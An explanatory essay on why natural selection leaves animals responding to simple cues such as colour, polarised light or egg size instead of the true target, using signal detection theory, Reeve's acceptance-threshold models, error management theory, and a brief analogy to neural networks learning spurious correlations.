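# Why natural selection settles for crude perceptual cues rather than true targets

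## What it means to respond to a cue instead of a target

Many animals recognise a mate, an egg, a predator or a stretch of water by one or two simple features, such as a colour, a size or a sheen. This usually works because the feature and the target ordinarily occur together. When some other object has the feature, the animal responds to that object too, so a beetle may court a bottle or a bird may brood a lump of plaster. Ethologists, the biologists who study behaviour, have deliberately provoked such mistakes since the 1930s, when Niko Tinbergen offered birds oversized dummy eggs. Explanations differ on why natural selection left these animals with rules so easy to fool. Some treat the rule as a compromise that takes little effort to use and is nearly always right, while others deny that there was any compromise. Deciding between them for a particular animal takes some arithmetic. Similar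 arithmetic applies to artificial neural networks, which can also come to respond to something that merely accompanies the target their designers intended.

### Beetles, mayflies and gulls

In September 1981 the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz found male jewel beetles trying to mate with discarded beer bottles near Dongara in Western Australia. The males fly a metre or two above the ground, looking for females, which are large, flightless and golden-brown. The bottles were squat "stubbies" of golden-brown glass with small bumps near the base. Gwynne and Rentz set four of them on open ground. Two attracted beetles within half an hour, and six males mounted the bottles in total, according to KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013). The males stayed until someone pulled them off, and one held on while ants bit his genitals. Bottles of other shades drew no beetles,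 according to Crew, in *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle*. This is decent evidence that colour matters, though the experiment was very small. The bumps may also matter, but that is a guess based on their likeness to the dimples on a female's back. KUNC adds that brewers later removed the bumps and the beetles lost interest, but gives no source.

The mayfly case rests on much better experiments. Mayflies lay their eggs on water, but near Budapest they also lay them on dry asphalt, where the eggs die. Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998), in *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?*, laid sheets of different materials on a road beside a mountain creek and counted the insects that landed on a ten-centimetre square in 30 seconds. In the busiest half-minute for one species, 166 landed on shiny black plastic and none on shiny white plastic or aluminium foil. Smell and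 temperature are unlikely to explain the difference, because both plastics were polyethylene and the sheets were equally warm. Darkness alone is also unlikely to explain it, because a matt black cloth about as dark as the black plastic drew hardly any insects.

Polarisation set the black plastic apart. Light reflected off water vibrates mostly horizontally, and so did 55 percent of the light from the black plastic, against 9 percent for the matt black cloth. When Kriska and colleagues held the plastic upright, so that the reflected light no longer vibrated horizontally, the mayflies ignored it.

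Herring gulls roll stray eggs back into the nest, so it is easy to test what a gull will accept as an egg. A group at Groningen offered them dummies of many sizes, shapes and colours, and Delius (1984) summarised the results in a review of *The Herring Gull and its Egg*. Among dummies between half and twice the normal length, gulls were generally more likely to retrieve the larger ones. They also retrieved cylinders and prisms, though less readily. They preferred green to brown, although brown is closer to the usual colour of their eggs. They preferred a green dummy with dense dark speckles, one and a half times the size of a real egg, to the real egg itself.

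*Tinbergen revisited* points out that in Tinbergen's original data, herring gull chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one. Textbooks often cite him as finding that the chicks peck most at a red patch on the parent's bill.

### Cues, targets and things that mislead

A *cue* is a perceptible feature that an animal or a network responds to, such as golden-brown gloss or horizontally polarised light. The *target* is the thing or state for which selection or training shaped the response, such as a female beetle, a body of water or the gull's own egg. A cue can be a combination of features. In the Groningen tests, a dummy's size, shape, colour and speckling each seemed to add separately to its appeal.

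A *misleading stimulus* carries the cue but is not the target. A *supernormal stimulus* exaggerates the cue and draws a stronger response than the natural object does. Barrett credits the term to Tinbergen in *Supernormal Stimuli*. Many misleading stimuli are not supernormal. For example, the Groningen group made plain dummies to imitate natural eggs, and gulls retrieved them even though they worked less well than real eggs.

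It is often hard to tell whether a cue is supernormal. Gwynne and Rentz proposed that the bottle was a "supernormal releaser" of mating, as Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize WINNER* reports, but their test set out only bottles, so it cannot show that a male would choose a bottle over a female. The case for asphalt is also uncertain. *Color polarization vision mediates the strength of an evolutionary trap* (Robertson and Horváth, 2018) gives polarisation of 80 to 100 percent for smooth, dark artificial surfaces and 30 to 80 percent for natural water, which would make asphalt supernormal. Yet the 1998 measurements gave about 31 percent for dry asphalt, at the low end of the range for water. The viewing angle probably explains part of the gap, since the higher range holds near the angle at which reflection polarises light most and the 1998 comparison used a shallower view.

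*A potential evolutionary trap for the extended phenotype of a nematomorph parasite* examined mantids infected by a worm that drives its host into water, where the worm must live as an adult. Strongly polarised reflections were a reliable sign of water that lasts all year. But asphalt reflects light in much the same way, and infected mantids walked on asphalt roads more often than on concrete ones. Robertson and Horváth call situations like this *evolutionary traps*, in which rapid change leads animals to prefer something worse for them.

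### Four outcomes and one average

Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists adopted to study perception, sorts every encounter by two facts: whether the target is there and whether the animal responds. *Beyond detection rate* gives the standard names for the four combinations. For a male jewel beetle they look like this:

| | Female present | No female, only a bottle |
|---|---|---|
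| He responds | Hit: he mates | False alarm: he wastes hours and may die |
| He does not respond | Miss: he loses a mating | Correct rejection: he flies on |

A *false alarm*, then, is responding when the target is absent, and a *miss* is failing to respond when it is present. Selection does not judge a rule by its most embarrassing failure. What counts is the average payoff over all encounters, in surviving offspring, with each outcome weighted by how often it happens. Let $p$ be the share of encounters in which the target is present, $h$ the proportion of targets that the animal accepts, and $f$ the proportion of non-targets that it accepts. With $V$ for the payoff of each outcome, the average is

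$$W = p\,[\,hV_{\text{hit}} + (1-h)V_{\text{miss}}\,] + (1-p)\,[\,fV_{\text{false alarm}} + (1-f)V_{\text{correct rejection}}\,].$$

To illustrate the weighting with invented numbers, suppose a mating gains a male 10 units, an afternoon on a bottle loses him 50, and ignoring a female or a bottle has no effect. If one encounter in a thousand is with a bottle and he mounts everything brown and shiny, he averages 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 50, or 9.94 units per encounter. A male who never mistook a bottle for a female would average 9.99, about half of one percent more, before subtracting the resources his better eyes would require.

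This calculation can apply even when no animal is weighing up its options. *RecA-mediated homology search as a nearly optimal signal detection system* (2010) applies the same kind of average to a protein that finds matching stretches of DNA. However, the calculation leaves out how one encounter affects the next. *The erroneous signals of detection theory* uses mathematical models to show that when the chance of danger extends to future decisions, more predators can make it better for prey to react less to an ambiguous sign, the opposite of what the simple theory predicts.

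### Responding too readily and failing to tell apart

When an animal falls for a dummy, we can ask why it responds so readily and why it cannot tell the dummy from the real thing. People tend to combine these into the single question of why the animal was fooled.

Readiness is a matter of the *threshold*, the strength of cue above which the animal responds. Telling apart is a matter of *discriminability*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime": the distance between the average cue strength of targets and of non-targets, in standard deviations. If cue strength follows a normal curve of the same width for both, an observer can recover d′ from behaviour alone:

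$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{target}} - \mu_{\text{non-target}}}{\sigma} = z(h) - z(f)$$

The two $\mu$ values are the average cue strengths, $\sigma$ is the common standard deviation, and $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.98)$ is about 2.05.

We can learn little about why an animal errs from its false-alarm rate alone. Suppose a gull and a tern each accept half of the dummy eggs they meet, but the gull accepts 98 percent of real eggs and the tern 69 percent. Their d′, which measures how well they separate eggs from dummies, is then about 2.05 for the gull and 0.5 for the tern. The gull separates them quite well but has a very lenient threshold. If its threshold moved to the midpoint between the averages for eggs and dummies, it would judge about 85 percent of both kinds correctly. With the same adjustment, the tern would judge only about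 60 percent correctly.

Payoffs can shift the threshold, but they don't move the two averages further apart. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains that people shift their threshold when the rewards for hits and the penalties for false alarms change, and *How honey bees make fast and accurate decisions* treats the bee's threshold as open to the same influence. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, quoted in *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017), remarked that treating a stick as a snake is better than ignoring a possible snake. This explains well why people jump at sticks, but not why a stick looks like a snake in the first place, or why selection did not produce an eye that tells them apart at a glance.

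The gap between cue and target is wider still with supernormal stimuli. If a gull's response grows with the size of the egg, any threshold low enough to accept its own egg also accepts one twice as long. To reject the larger egg, the gull would need a second test, an upper limit on size. Gulls may have a trace of such a limit, since the Groningen group also found a weaker preference for eggs of normal size, which they attributed to fear of the largest dummies.

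Sometimes discriminability is poor because the senses do not pick up the difference. Santer and Allen (2025), in *Insect visual perception and pest control*, warn against judging an insect's stimuli by human sight. People resolve about 60 cycles of a striped pattern per degree of visual angle, while the red palm weevil, which sees well compared with other insects and their relatives, resolves 0.33. A beetle may not see the detail that lets people recognize a bottle. In other cases the senses pick up the difference, but the response rule ignores it or uses it backwards. A gull that prefers the larger of two eggs, for example, has plainly registered their sizes.

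### The candidate explanations and the order of checking

Four explanations cover most of what biologists have proposed.

- One error may have cost the animal much more than the other, so that selection pushed the threshold toward the cheaper error; the psychologists Martie Haselton and Daniel Nettle call this claim *error management theory*.
- Finer discrimination has a price in larger eyes, more nervous tissue, slower decisions or rejected targets, and the price may exceed what the animal would save.
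- Misleading stimuli may have been too rare for the mistakes to matter, an idea that the psychologist John Staddon extended to supernormal stimuli, whose exaggerated forms animals hardly ever met in nature.
- The cue may not be an economical solution at all, because the preference is a by-product of how the senses work (a *sensory bias*, which *Structural manipulations of a shelter resource reveal underlying preference functions* sets beside the cost-benefit account) or because selection has not yet caught up with a change.

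More than one of these can hold for the same animal. Delius considers it obvious that herring gulls, unlike some other birds, face no selection for precise egg recognition. If he is right, a gull suffers no penalty for accepting a giant green egg because misleading eggs are rare. That rarity does not explain why gulls prefer green, and Delius finds it surprising that such arbitrary preferences are so definite.

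A study of a given case should start with the animal's threshold for responding. Researchers would measure the hit and false-alarm rates, estimate how often the animal meets the target, and weigh the harm done by misses and false alarms to calculate which threshold would have served it best. If the observed threshold is close to that one, this explains the animal's readiness to respond but not its poor discrimination. The next steps are to estimate the time and energy a finer check would take, then count the misleading stimuli, because a finer check benefits the animal only if the false alarms it prevents are frequent and harmful enough to outweigh the resources it uses. The count has to reflect the conditions in which the response evolved. Beer bottles and asphalt roads are far too recent to have shaped the responses they trigger, whereas birds that raise cuckoos have faced a natural and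 harmful imitation for much longer.

Explanations that involve no trade-off come last because they gain most support when a trade-off fails to explain the behavior, for example when an easy check would clearly have improved an animal's fitness but the animal still lacks it. They can also be true when a trade-off does seem to explain the behavior. A sensory bias that happens to do little harm will look just like a good trade-off, and telling the two apart takes other evidence, such as the same preference in related species that never had a use for it.

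### Why the question arises for neural networks

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as a photograph into an output such as a label. In *gradient training*, a program runs the network on a batch of examples and computes the *loss*, which measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. It then calculates the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The update is $w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla L(w)$, where $w$ is the weights, $L$ is the average loss and $\eta$ is the step size. The program may repeat this millions of times.

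A neural network's training loss is an average over examples, so common kinds of example affect it more than rare ones, just as common encounters have more effect on an animal's average payoff. Suppose a network is trained to recognise cows, and in 999 of every 1,000 training photographs a cow is present exactly when there is grass. Grass is then a cue, and the cow is the target. A network that responds to grass gets one photograph in a thousand wrong, so learning to respond to the cow instead would correct only that one error.

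## Working out the best threshold for responding

An animal with imperfect senses will make mistakes wherever it sets its threshold. The best threshold is the one whose mistakes do the least harm on average, and signal detection theory gives a formula for it. We can use this formula to ask whether an animal that responds to almost anything is badly adapted or is doing as well as its senses allow.

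### Two curves and a cut-off

A small mammal feeding in long grass hears a rustle. Predators make louder rustles than the wind does on average, but some gusts are loud and some predators tread softly. If we recorded thousands of wind rustles and plotted how often each loudness occurred, the plot might look like a bell curve. Predator rustles would form a second bell curve further to the right, partly overlapping the first. A rustle in the overlap could have come from either source. Faces pose the same problem. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a scowl, which can mean that someone is angry or merely concentrating.

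The horizontal axis shows the strength of the cue as the animal registers it, not as a microphone would record it. The same sound can affect the nervous system slightly differently each time, and this internal noise widens the curves just as variation in the sounds does. So d′ depends on both the sounds and the animal's hearing. Sumner and Sumner, in *Signal detection*, point out that the theory cannot separate the two influences.

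The animal flees from anything above a cut-off on this axis. The share of the predator curve above the cut-off is the hit rate, and the share of the wind curve above it is the false-alarm rate. Lowering the cut-off turns some misses into hits, but also some correct rejections into false alarms. As long as d′ stays the same, the animal can reduce one type of error only by increasing the other.

Sumner and Sumner describe a ferret that behaved much like this. It had learned to report whether it heard a tone in background noise by going to one of two water spouts. The experimenters kept the tone the same and varied how much water each spout gave. When the "yes" spout gave five times as much, the ferret was much more likely to go there. Across sessions, its hit and false-alarm rates rose and fell together, close to the curve that the theory predicts for a d′ of 1.4.

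### Deriving the rule

Take a single cue strength $x$. Let $f_T(x)$ be the height of the target curve at that point and $f_N(x)$ the height of the non-target curve. As before, $p$ is the frequency of the target and each $V$ is the payoff of an outcome. Encounters at this cue strength contribute the following to the animal's average payoff:

$$\text{if it responds:}\quad p\,f_T(x)\,V_{\text{hit}} + (1-p)\,f_N(x)\,V_{\text{false alarm}}$$

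$$\text{if it does not:}\quad p\,f_T(x)\,V_{\text{miss}} + (1-p)\,f_N(x)\,V_{\text{correct rejection}}$$

Responding is better when the first line is larger than the second. Gathering the target terms on one side and the non-target terms on the other gives the rule:

$$\frac{f_T(x)}{f_N(x)} > \frac{1-p}{p}\times\frac{V_{\text{correct rejection}}-V_{\text{false alarm}}}{V_{\text{hit}}-V_{\text{miss}}}$$

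The left side is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely this cue strength is when the target is present than when it is absent. The right side is a single number, the critical ratio $\beta$, which equals the odds against the target being present multiplied by the harm of a false alarm relative to that of a miss.

If the curves have equal width, with non-targets centred on 0 and targets on d′, the likelihood ratio is $e^{d'x - d'^2/2}$. This rises steadily with $x$, so one cut-off is enough, and it lies at

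$$x^* = \frac{d'}{2} + \frac{\ln\beta}{d'}$$

When $\beta$ is 1, the best cut-off is halfway between the two averages. A smaller $\beta$ moves the cut-off to the left, so the animal responds more readily. If non-targets vary much more than targets, the likelihood ratio rises and then falls, and the best rule is to accept only a middle band. A gull that rejected giant eggs would be following such a rule.

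Animals don't have to do this algebra, because they can reach the same threshold by trial and error. In *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making*, De la Cuesta-Ferrer, Koß and colleagues (2025) trained four rats to sort chords into low and high by poking their noses into one of two ports. They varied how often each chord came up and how often a correct answer earned a reward. The rats settled on cut-offs that maximised their total reward in every condition, and so did pigeons that sorted shades of grey. In one pair of conditions, the rewards on offer for each chord were in the same proportions but half as large in one condition as in the other. Since $\beta$ contains only ratios, the best cut-off should be the same in both. The animals' cut-offs did depend on relative rewards and not on the total.

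### A predator one time in twenty

Suppose that a rustle is a predator 5 percent of the time. Missing a predator costs the animal 100 units, a needless flight costs 1, and the other two outcomes cost nothing. The critical ratio is then

$$\beta = \frac{0.95}{0.05}\times\frac{1}{100} = 0.19$$

The animal should flee even from a sound that is about five times more likely to occur when the source is wind than when it is a predator. This is equivalent to fleeing whenever the chance of a predator exceeds 1 in 101.

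If the animal's hearing gives it a d′ of 1, the best cut-off is 0.5 + ln(0.19), or about −1.16, which is more than a standard deviation below the average harmless rustle. With this cut-off, the animal responds to about 98 percent of the rustles made by predators and about 88 percent of those made by wind. The table compares this cut-off with some others.

| Cut-off | Predators escaped | Harmless rustles that cause flight | Average cost per rustle |
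|---|---|---|---|
| Always flee | 100% | 100% | 0.95 |
| −1.16 (the best) | 98% | 88% | 0.91 |
| 0 | 84% | 50% | 1.27 |
| 0.5 (the midpoint) | 69% | 31% | 1.84 |
| Never flee | 0% | 0% | 5.00 |

An animal with the best threshold is wrong about five out of six rustles. An animal that never fled would be right 95 percent of the time, but its errors would do more than five times as much harm.

The first animal can tell predator rustles from harmless ones to some extent, although to an observer it would appear to run from everything. If an experimenter played it 20 rustles of each kind, it would flee from about 20 of the predator rustles and 17 or 18 of the harmless ones, a difference too small to detect reliably. But only about one in 150 of the rustles it ignores comes from a predator, compared with one in 20 of all rustles. Its d′ is still 1, and no other threshold would serve an animal with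 this hearing better.

If predators become rarer, the same animal should look far more discerning, even though its hearing is unchanged. If predators cause 1 percent of rustles, the critical ratio rises to 0.99 and the best cut-off to 0.49. The animal then flees from 31 percent of harmless rustles and misses about 30 percent of predators. Heavy background noise can favour a high threshold even against a deadly predator. *Signal detection, acceptance thresholds and the evolution of animal recognition systems* (Suarez, Scharf and colleagues, 2020) lists a study which found that this can be true of rainforest crickets hunted by bats.

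According to *The erroneous signals of detection theory*, when one rustle helps the animal judge the next, the best threshold also depends on how likely the animal is to die of something else and how strongly danger now predicts danger later.

### Reeve's acceptance thresholds

In 1989 the biologist H. Kern Reeve modelled the same trade-off for animals that must decide whether to accept another member of their species. The standard example is a honeybee guard, who stands at the hive entrance, admitting nestmates and fighting off robbers from other hives. She compares each incoming bee's odour with a stored template of how her colony smells. Reeve's axis therefore measures *dissimilarity* from the template, and the guard accepts any bee below the threshold. Here a nestmate is the target and acceptance is the response.

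The models take as given how dissimilar desirable and undesirable individuals are from the template, how often the animal meets each, and how accepting or rejecting them affects its fitness. Reeve used these to work out the threshold with the highest expected fitness. The distributions of dissimilarity can have any shape. Psychologists, by contrast, usually assume equally wide bell curves and use hits and false alarms to measure where a subject's threshold is, without explaining why it is there.

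There are six models because a decision has different consequences in different tasks. Liebert and Starks (2004) set out the main predictions in *The action component of recognition systems*. In every task, the threshold should become stricter as accepting the wrong individual becomes more harmful. The effect of encounter rates depends on whether the animal is a guard, which can accept many individuals, or a searcher, which commits to the one it accepts.

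For a guard, more intruders mean a lower $p$ and a higher critical ratio, so she should be stricter. A searcher may need to be stricter when good candidates are common. A female who accepts a male gives up the chance of a better one, and that chance is worth more when there are many good males. Liebert and Starks cite an experiment on field crickets, whose females prefer males that chirp fast. Females that had just heard a fast call responded less to a slow one than females that had heard only slow calls.

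At the extremes, the best threshold may be to accept everything or nothing. A moorhen that has not begun to lay destroys any egg she finds in her nest, which makes sense because $p$ is then zero. Parents that nest alone have almost no chance of finding a stranger's chick among their own, so they can safely feed any chick in the nest.

### Robbed hives and displaced wasps

Honeybee colonies rob each other's honey when flowers give little nectar, and persistent robbing can kill a colony. In Florida, Stephen Downs and Francis Ratnieks followed hives over several weeks as the citrus trees came into bloom and robbing died away. The guard bees became steadily more lenient until they accepted every bee. This fits Reeve's prediction, but what Downs, Ratnieks and colleagues called odour convergence could also explain it. If colonies smell more alike when nectar is plentiful, guards will admit more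 strangers without changing their threshold.

A faster experiment makes that explanation much less likely for at least one case. In *En garde*, Couvillon, Robinson and colleagues (2008) worked with seven hives in Sheffield in October, when nectar was scarce. They placed bees one at a time on the entrance platforms of five of the hives and recorded for three minutes whether the guards attacked. The observer did not know where each bee came from. They then put a dish of strong sugar solution at a sixth hive, which sent its foragers out to search the area and rob the neighbours. They resumed testing 15 minutes later. The experiment used 960 bees.

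Acceptance of nestmates fell from 74 to 52 percent, and acceptance of strangers from 59 to 30 percent. The number of guards rose only from 1.9 to 2.3 per entrance, and the first guard to touch a bee had become stricter, so extra guards cannot account for most of the change. Fifteen minutes is also very little time for a colony's smell to change. The guards had not learned to pick out the robbers either, since they treated bees from the robbing hive and from an uninvolved seventh hive alike.

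The formulas for d′ and the cut-off separate the two possible changes. The guards' d′ was about 0.4 before the robbing and 0.6 after it, so they were poor at telling bees apart throughout. Their cut-off moved clearly in the predicted direction, by about two thirds of a standard deviation toward rejection, and as a result they rejected nearly half of their own nestmates. We can't tell whether the shift was the right size, because nobody measured how much a robber or the loss of a nestmate harms a colony.

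In *Context-dependent nestmate discrimination in the paper wasp, Polistes dominulus*, Starks, Fischer and colleagues (1998) compared aggression among wasps placed together in pairs and threes. They ran 237 trials, 130 of which included a piece of nest with eggs and brood. The wasps discriminated between nestmates and strangers only when a nestmate or a piece of familiar nest was present as a sign that their colony was close. Reeve's models predict this if a stranger near the nest may steal brood or take over the nest, while a stranger met elsewhere does little harm.

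The piece of nest might instead have helped the wasps recognise strangers by giving them a fresh sample of the home odour for comparison. A honeybee experiment that Sumner and Sumner reanalysed is weak evidence against this. When researchers tested guards in plastic arenas away from the hive, colony odour shifted the guards' threshold but made no significant difference to d′.

### Thirty years of tests

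In *The evolution of conspecific acceptance threshold models*, Scharf, Suarez and colleagues (2020) reviewed 361 papers that cited Reeve's work. Only 45 had drawn a hypothesis directly from his models. Of these, 79.5 percent agreed with the prediction, 9.1 percent disagreed and 11.4 percent agreed in part (35, 4 and 5 papers out of 44). Reeve was one of the reviewers. The review is a count, not a formal meta-analysis, so a large, clean experiment gets no more weight than a small one.

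The support is also narrower than the total suggests. About three quarters of the tests were of the simplest guard model, and none were of the model of an animal that searches repeatedly for mates. In 43 percent of the papers, the cues changed along with the threshold, so those studies do not isolate a threshold shift. The prediction that has held up best is that guards become stricter when intruders are more frequent or do more harm.

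Some studies have found patterns of error that a shift in threshold alone does not explain. In one, *Polistes biglumis* wasps accepted more intruders and also rejected more nestmates when a parasitic wasp species had invaded their nests. A shift of threshold along fixed curves cannot increase both errors. The parasites must have made the two groups harder to tell apart or interfered in some other way, and Scharf and colleagues suggest that they manipulate their hosts. When researchers moved resin, a source of recognition odours, between stingless bee hives, one error could rise without the other falling, though the hives varied so much that some unmeasured factor may have been responsible.

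### Mistakes in applying the theory

An animal can perceive a difference without acting on it. As Liebert and Starks put it, "No action ≠ no recognition." Two species of *Brachyponera* ant did not attack strangers from their own population, but they did treat them differently when touching antennae and sharing food. An experimenter who counted only attacks would have missed this. One remedy is to test the animal where errors have different consequences, as Starks and colleagues did.

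Calculating d′ also helps, as carpenter ants show. In data that Sumner and Sumner reanalysed, ants showed some aggression toward 82 percent of strangers and 56 percent of nestmates, which looks like weak discrimination. If only encounters with four or more aggressive acts are counted, the figures fall to 38 and 10 percent, and discrimination looks much sharper. But d′ is about 0.8 by the first count and 1.0 by the second, so most of the apparent difference comes from how much aggression the experimenter required before counting an encounter.

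The opposite error is to infer a more lenient threshold from a rise in false alarms alone. Honeybee guards accepted more strangers in the plastic arenas than at their own hives. Sumner and Sumner found that the guards had become more lenient, but that their d′ had also fallen. At the hive, guards accepted 81 percent of nestmates and 13 percent of strangers, which gives a d′ of 2.0 and a cut-off slightly on the strict side of the midpoint. Sumner and Sumner report a d′ of 2.11 and a slightly lenient cut-off, which do not follow from those two rates.

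Another mistake is to treat the curves as fixed when the other party can evolve. Robber bees do not evolve in 15 minutes, and beer bottles do not evolve at all, but a parasite that depends on being mistaken for something else will come under selection to resemble it. Sheehan and Reeve (2020), in *Evolutionarily stable investments in recognition systems explain patterns of discrimination failure*, modelled this as a tug-of-war. The discriminating animal and the true target both invest in accurate recognition, while the mimic invests in confusion. The chance of a correct choice is roughly the first two parties' share of the total effort. When all three invest, it settles at

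$$q = \frac{\Delta_{\text{target}}}{\Delta_{\text{target}}+\Delta_{\text{mimic}}}$$

where each $\Delta$ is how much that party gains from the outcome it prefers. If the mimic has three times as much at stake as the target, the discriminating animal chooses correctly only a quarter of the time. Its own stake does not appear in the result at all, because the target reduces its effort by exactly as much as the discriminating animal adds. That exact cancellation depends on the simple cost functions in the model. The general point is sturdier: an animal can have a great deal to lose from a mistake and still keep making it, because its opponent has more to gain.

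The most tempting mistake is to choose the fitness losses from each error after seeing the behaviour. Take the mammal that flees from 98 percent of predators and 88 percent of harmless rustles. We can infer only a critical ratio of 0.19 from its behaviour. If predators cause 5 percent of rustles, its threshold is optimal when a miss reduces fitness 100 times as much as a false alarm. That figure falls to 21 times if predators cause 20 percent of rustles and rises to about 520 times if they cause 1 percent. Almost any threshold is optimal for some combination of relative loss and predator frequency, so finding a combination that fits is no evidence that selection set the threshold there. Liebert and Starks concede that calculating the exact optimum may be impossible for many animals, since researchers rarely know the shapes of the curves or all the fitness losses. Researchers can still make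 a testable prediction, in advance, about which way the threshold should move when a fitness loss or an encounter rate changes.

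## When one error costs more than the other

According to error management theory, selection sets the threshold for a response by the average harm each error did to fitness over the generations in which the response evolved. Haselton and Buss (2000) argued in *Error Management Theory* that people have inherited biases toward the less harmful error. They expected such biases to be common because two errors almost never do exactly equal harm.

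### Smoke alarms and snakes

A smoke alarm that never went off for burnt toast would also fail to go off in some real fires. Manufacturers therefore make alarms sensitive enough to detect nearly every fire, and householders put up with the false alarms. Randolph Nesse, a specialist in evolutionary medicine, called this the *smoke-detector principle* and used it to explain why coughing, anxiety and other defences so often start when nothing is wrong.

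Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, considered an animal that sees something long and thin in the grass. They assumed nine sticks for every snake and a loss of 1 unit for a needless retreat. If the animal also loses 1 unit by failing to retreat from a snake, it should retreat only when a snake is at least nine times as likely as a stick to produce what it sees. If it loses 50 units by missing a snake, it should retreat even when a stick is five times as likely as a snake to produce that sight. Taking into account how rare snakes are, this means retreating whenever the chance that the object is a snake is at least 1 in 51.

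So far this is signal detection theory with new examples. Error management theory adds that the relevant losses are those our ancestors faced. Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues, in *The evolution of error* (2013), point out that the likelihood of a mistake and the harm it does have probably changed a great deal since then, so a bias that once helped people may now harm them. The theory can therefore explain mistakes that present-day losses would not justify, but it is harder to test because nobody can measure how much a mistake harmed our ancestors.

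Under the theory, the bias can also be in what people believe or perceive, not only in what they do. The psychologist John Neuhoff played people sounds from loudspeakers moving on cables. Listeners judged a sound that grew louder to be closer than a fading sound at the same distance. Haselton and Nettle explain this by arguing that getting ready too early does little harm, while getting ready too late can do a lot. If they are right, selection has altered the listener's sense of distance as well as the decision about when to react.

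### Reading a stranger's intentions

Haselton and Buss tested the theory on courtship. They reasoned that an ancestral man who wrongly thought a woman was interested lost some time and effort, while a man who overlooked real interest lost a chance to have a child. They therefore predicted that men would overestimate women's sexual interest. Because a woman who wrongly believed that a man would stay risked raising a child alone, they also predicted that women would underestimate men's commitment.

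In the first study, 217 undergraduates answered questions about men and women in general. Women agreed more strongly than men that men avoid commitment (4.52 versus 3.96 on a seven-point scale), while the sexes did not differ significantly in their views of women's commitment. The result for sexual interest was less clear, because men saw more of it than women did in behaviour such as smiling at someone at a party, whether the person smiling was a woman or a man.

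The second study, of 289 undergraduates, compared each sex's ratings of the other with two benchmarks: how people rated others of their own sex and how they rated themselves. These are the average ratings, on a scale from −3 to +3:

| | Rating by the other sex | Rating of others by the same sex | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's sexual intent | 0.12 | −0.34 | −1.69 |
| Men's commitment | −1.27 | −0.99 | 0.55 |
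| Men's sexual intent | 1.01 | 1.29 | 0.54 |
| Women's commitment | 1.29 | 1.17 | 2.04 |

Haselton and Buss counted a rating as a possible error only if it lay above or below both benchmarks. The ratings in the first two rows met this test, as the theory predicted, and those in the other two did not. But the benchmarks are far apart. Women rated their own sexual intent 1.35 points below that of other women, whereas men's ratings of women were only 0.46 points above women's ratings of other women. The size of men's error, if they make one, therefore depends mostly on which of the women's ratings we trust.

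The theory also implied that a man should not overestimate his sister's sexual interest, since he has no mating opportunity to miss. The 59 men with a full sister aged 15 or over did rate their sisters well below other women (−1.03 against 0.02). But women rated their brothers below other men by an even larger margin (−0.50 against 1.37), which Haselton and Buss had not predicted. Perhaps both sexes dislike attributing sexual motives to a sibling.

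### What later studies found

Other researchers have often found the same difference between men's and women's ratings, including in Norway and Japan, according to *Overperceiving desire, underestimating age* (Obrecht and Agrillo, 2026). But Perilloux (2015) questioned whether the difference is universal, after attempts to repeat the original result in Spain, Chile and France. In *The Misperception of Sexual Interest* (2012), 199 people met for short conversations, and the women underestimated the men's sexual interest, an error that the 2000 studies had not consistently found.

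Researchers disagree about whether men overestimate women's sexual interest. Carin Perilloux and Robert Kurzban ran three studies for *Do Men Overperceive Women's Sexual Interest?* (2015). Men still gave high ratings when they had an incentive to tell the truth, so they probably believed their ratings. Women thought other women understate their sexual intentions in questionnaires. Perilloux and Kurzban concluded that men might judge women accurately and manage the risk of error through their behaviour.

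Murray, Haselton and colleagues replied in 2017 with a study for which they had preregistered their predictions, and concluded that men do overestimate women's intent, according to the citation in Chicago Policy Review's *Sexual Adaptation and Miscommunication in the Age of #MeToo*. Both sides may be partly right. Fradera (2017) reports in *Men and women interpret the sexual intent behind dating behaviours very differently* that Engeler and Raghubir attributed about half of the gap to women's underreporting and the rest to men's overestimation.

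Part of the evidence may also come from a flawed calculation. Many studies subtract a partner's actual interest from the participant's estimate, then compare the average scores of men and women. Suppose everyone's actual interest is 5, men guess 4.5 and women guess 4. Men then score −0.5 and women −1, so men score higher even though both sexes underestimated. Jordann Brandner, Jadyn Pohlman and Gary Brase avoided this problem by using signal detection methods, first with 85 people and then with 271, who read short descriptions of someone's behaviour. In *New psychology research suggests sexual perception is more nuanced than previously thought*, Dolan (2021) reports that both sexes tended to underestimate sexual interest and that men showed no special bias. Brandner acknowledged that reading three sentences about smiling and conversation is a poor substitute for meeting someone.

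Hall, Xing and Brooks, in *Accurately Detecting Flirting*, had 52 pairs of strangers talk for 10 to 12 minutes. People judged conversations without flirting more accurately than conversations with it. A lenient threshold for seeing flirting would produce the opposite result, although the theory predicts such a threshold only for men.

The largest speed-dating study here suggests another cause. *Sex differences in misperceptions of sexual interest* (Lee, Sidari and colleagues, 2019) analysed 3,850 three-minute meetings among 1,226 students. Men perceived 0.44 points more interest than women on a seven-point scale, after adjusting for how interested the partner really was. The difference fell to 0.03 once the analysis included the rater's own interest in the partner, self-rated attractiveness and openness to uncommitted sex. Perceived interest was by far most strongly associated with the rater's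 own interest, and only weakly with the partner's actual interest.

Men may overestimate women's interest because they are more often interested themselves and project that interest onto women. This explanation weakens the case for a specialised male bias, but it does not rule out error management, because selection could have produced the overestimation through projection. The analysis also cannot fully establish the direction of causation, since people may become interested in those who seem to like them.

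Recent studies of arousal are just as hard to interpret. *Men who think they are attractive* (Hedrih, 2026) describes one in which men inferred stronger sexual intent when they felt more aroused. That could be projection, or arousal could register the value of an opportunity. *A Dress Is (Still) Not a Yes* (Landwehr, Landwehr and Schmidt, 2026) found that sexually aroused men relied too heavily on global cues when judging flirting. Using the wrong cues is a failure to tell interest from friendliness, which unequal costs do not explain.

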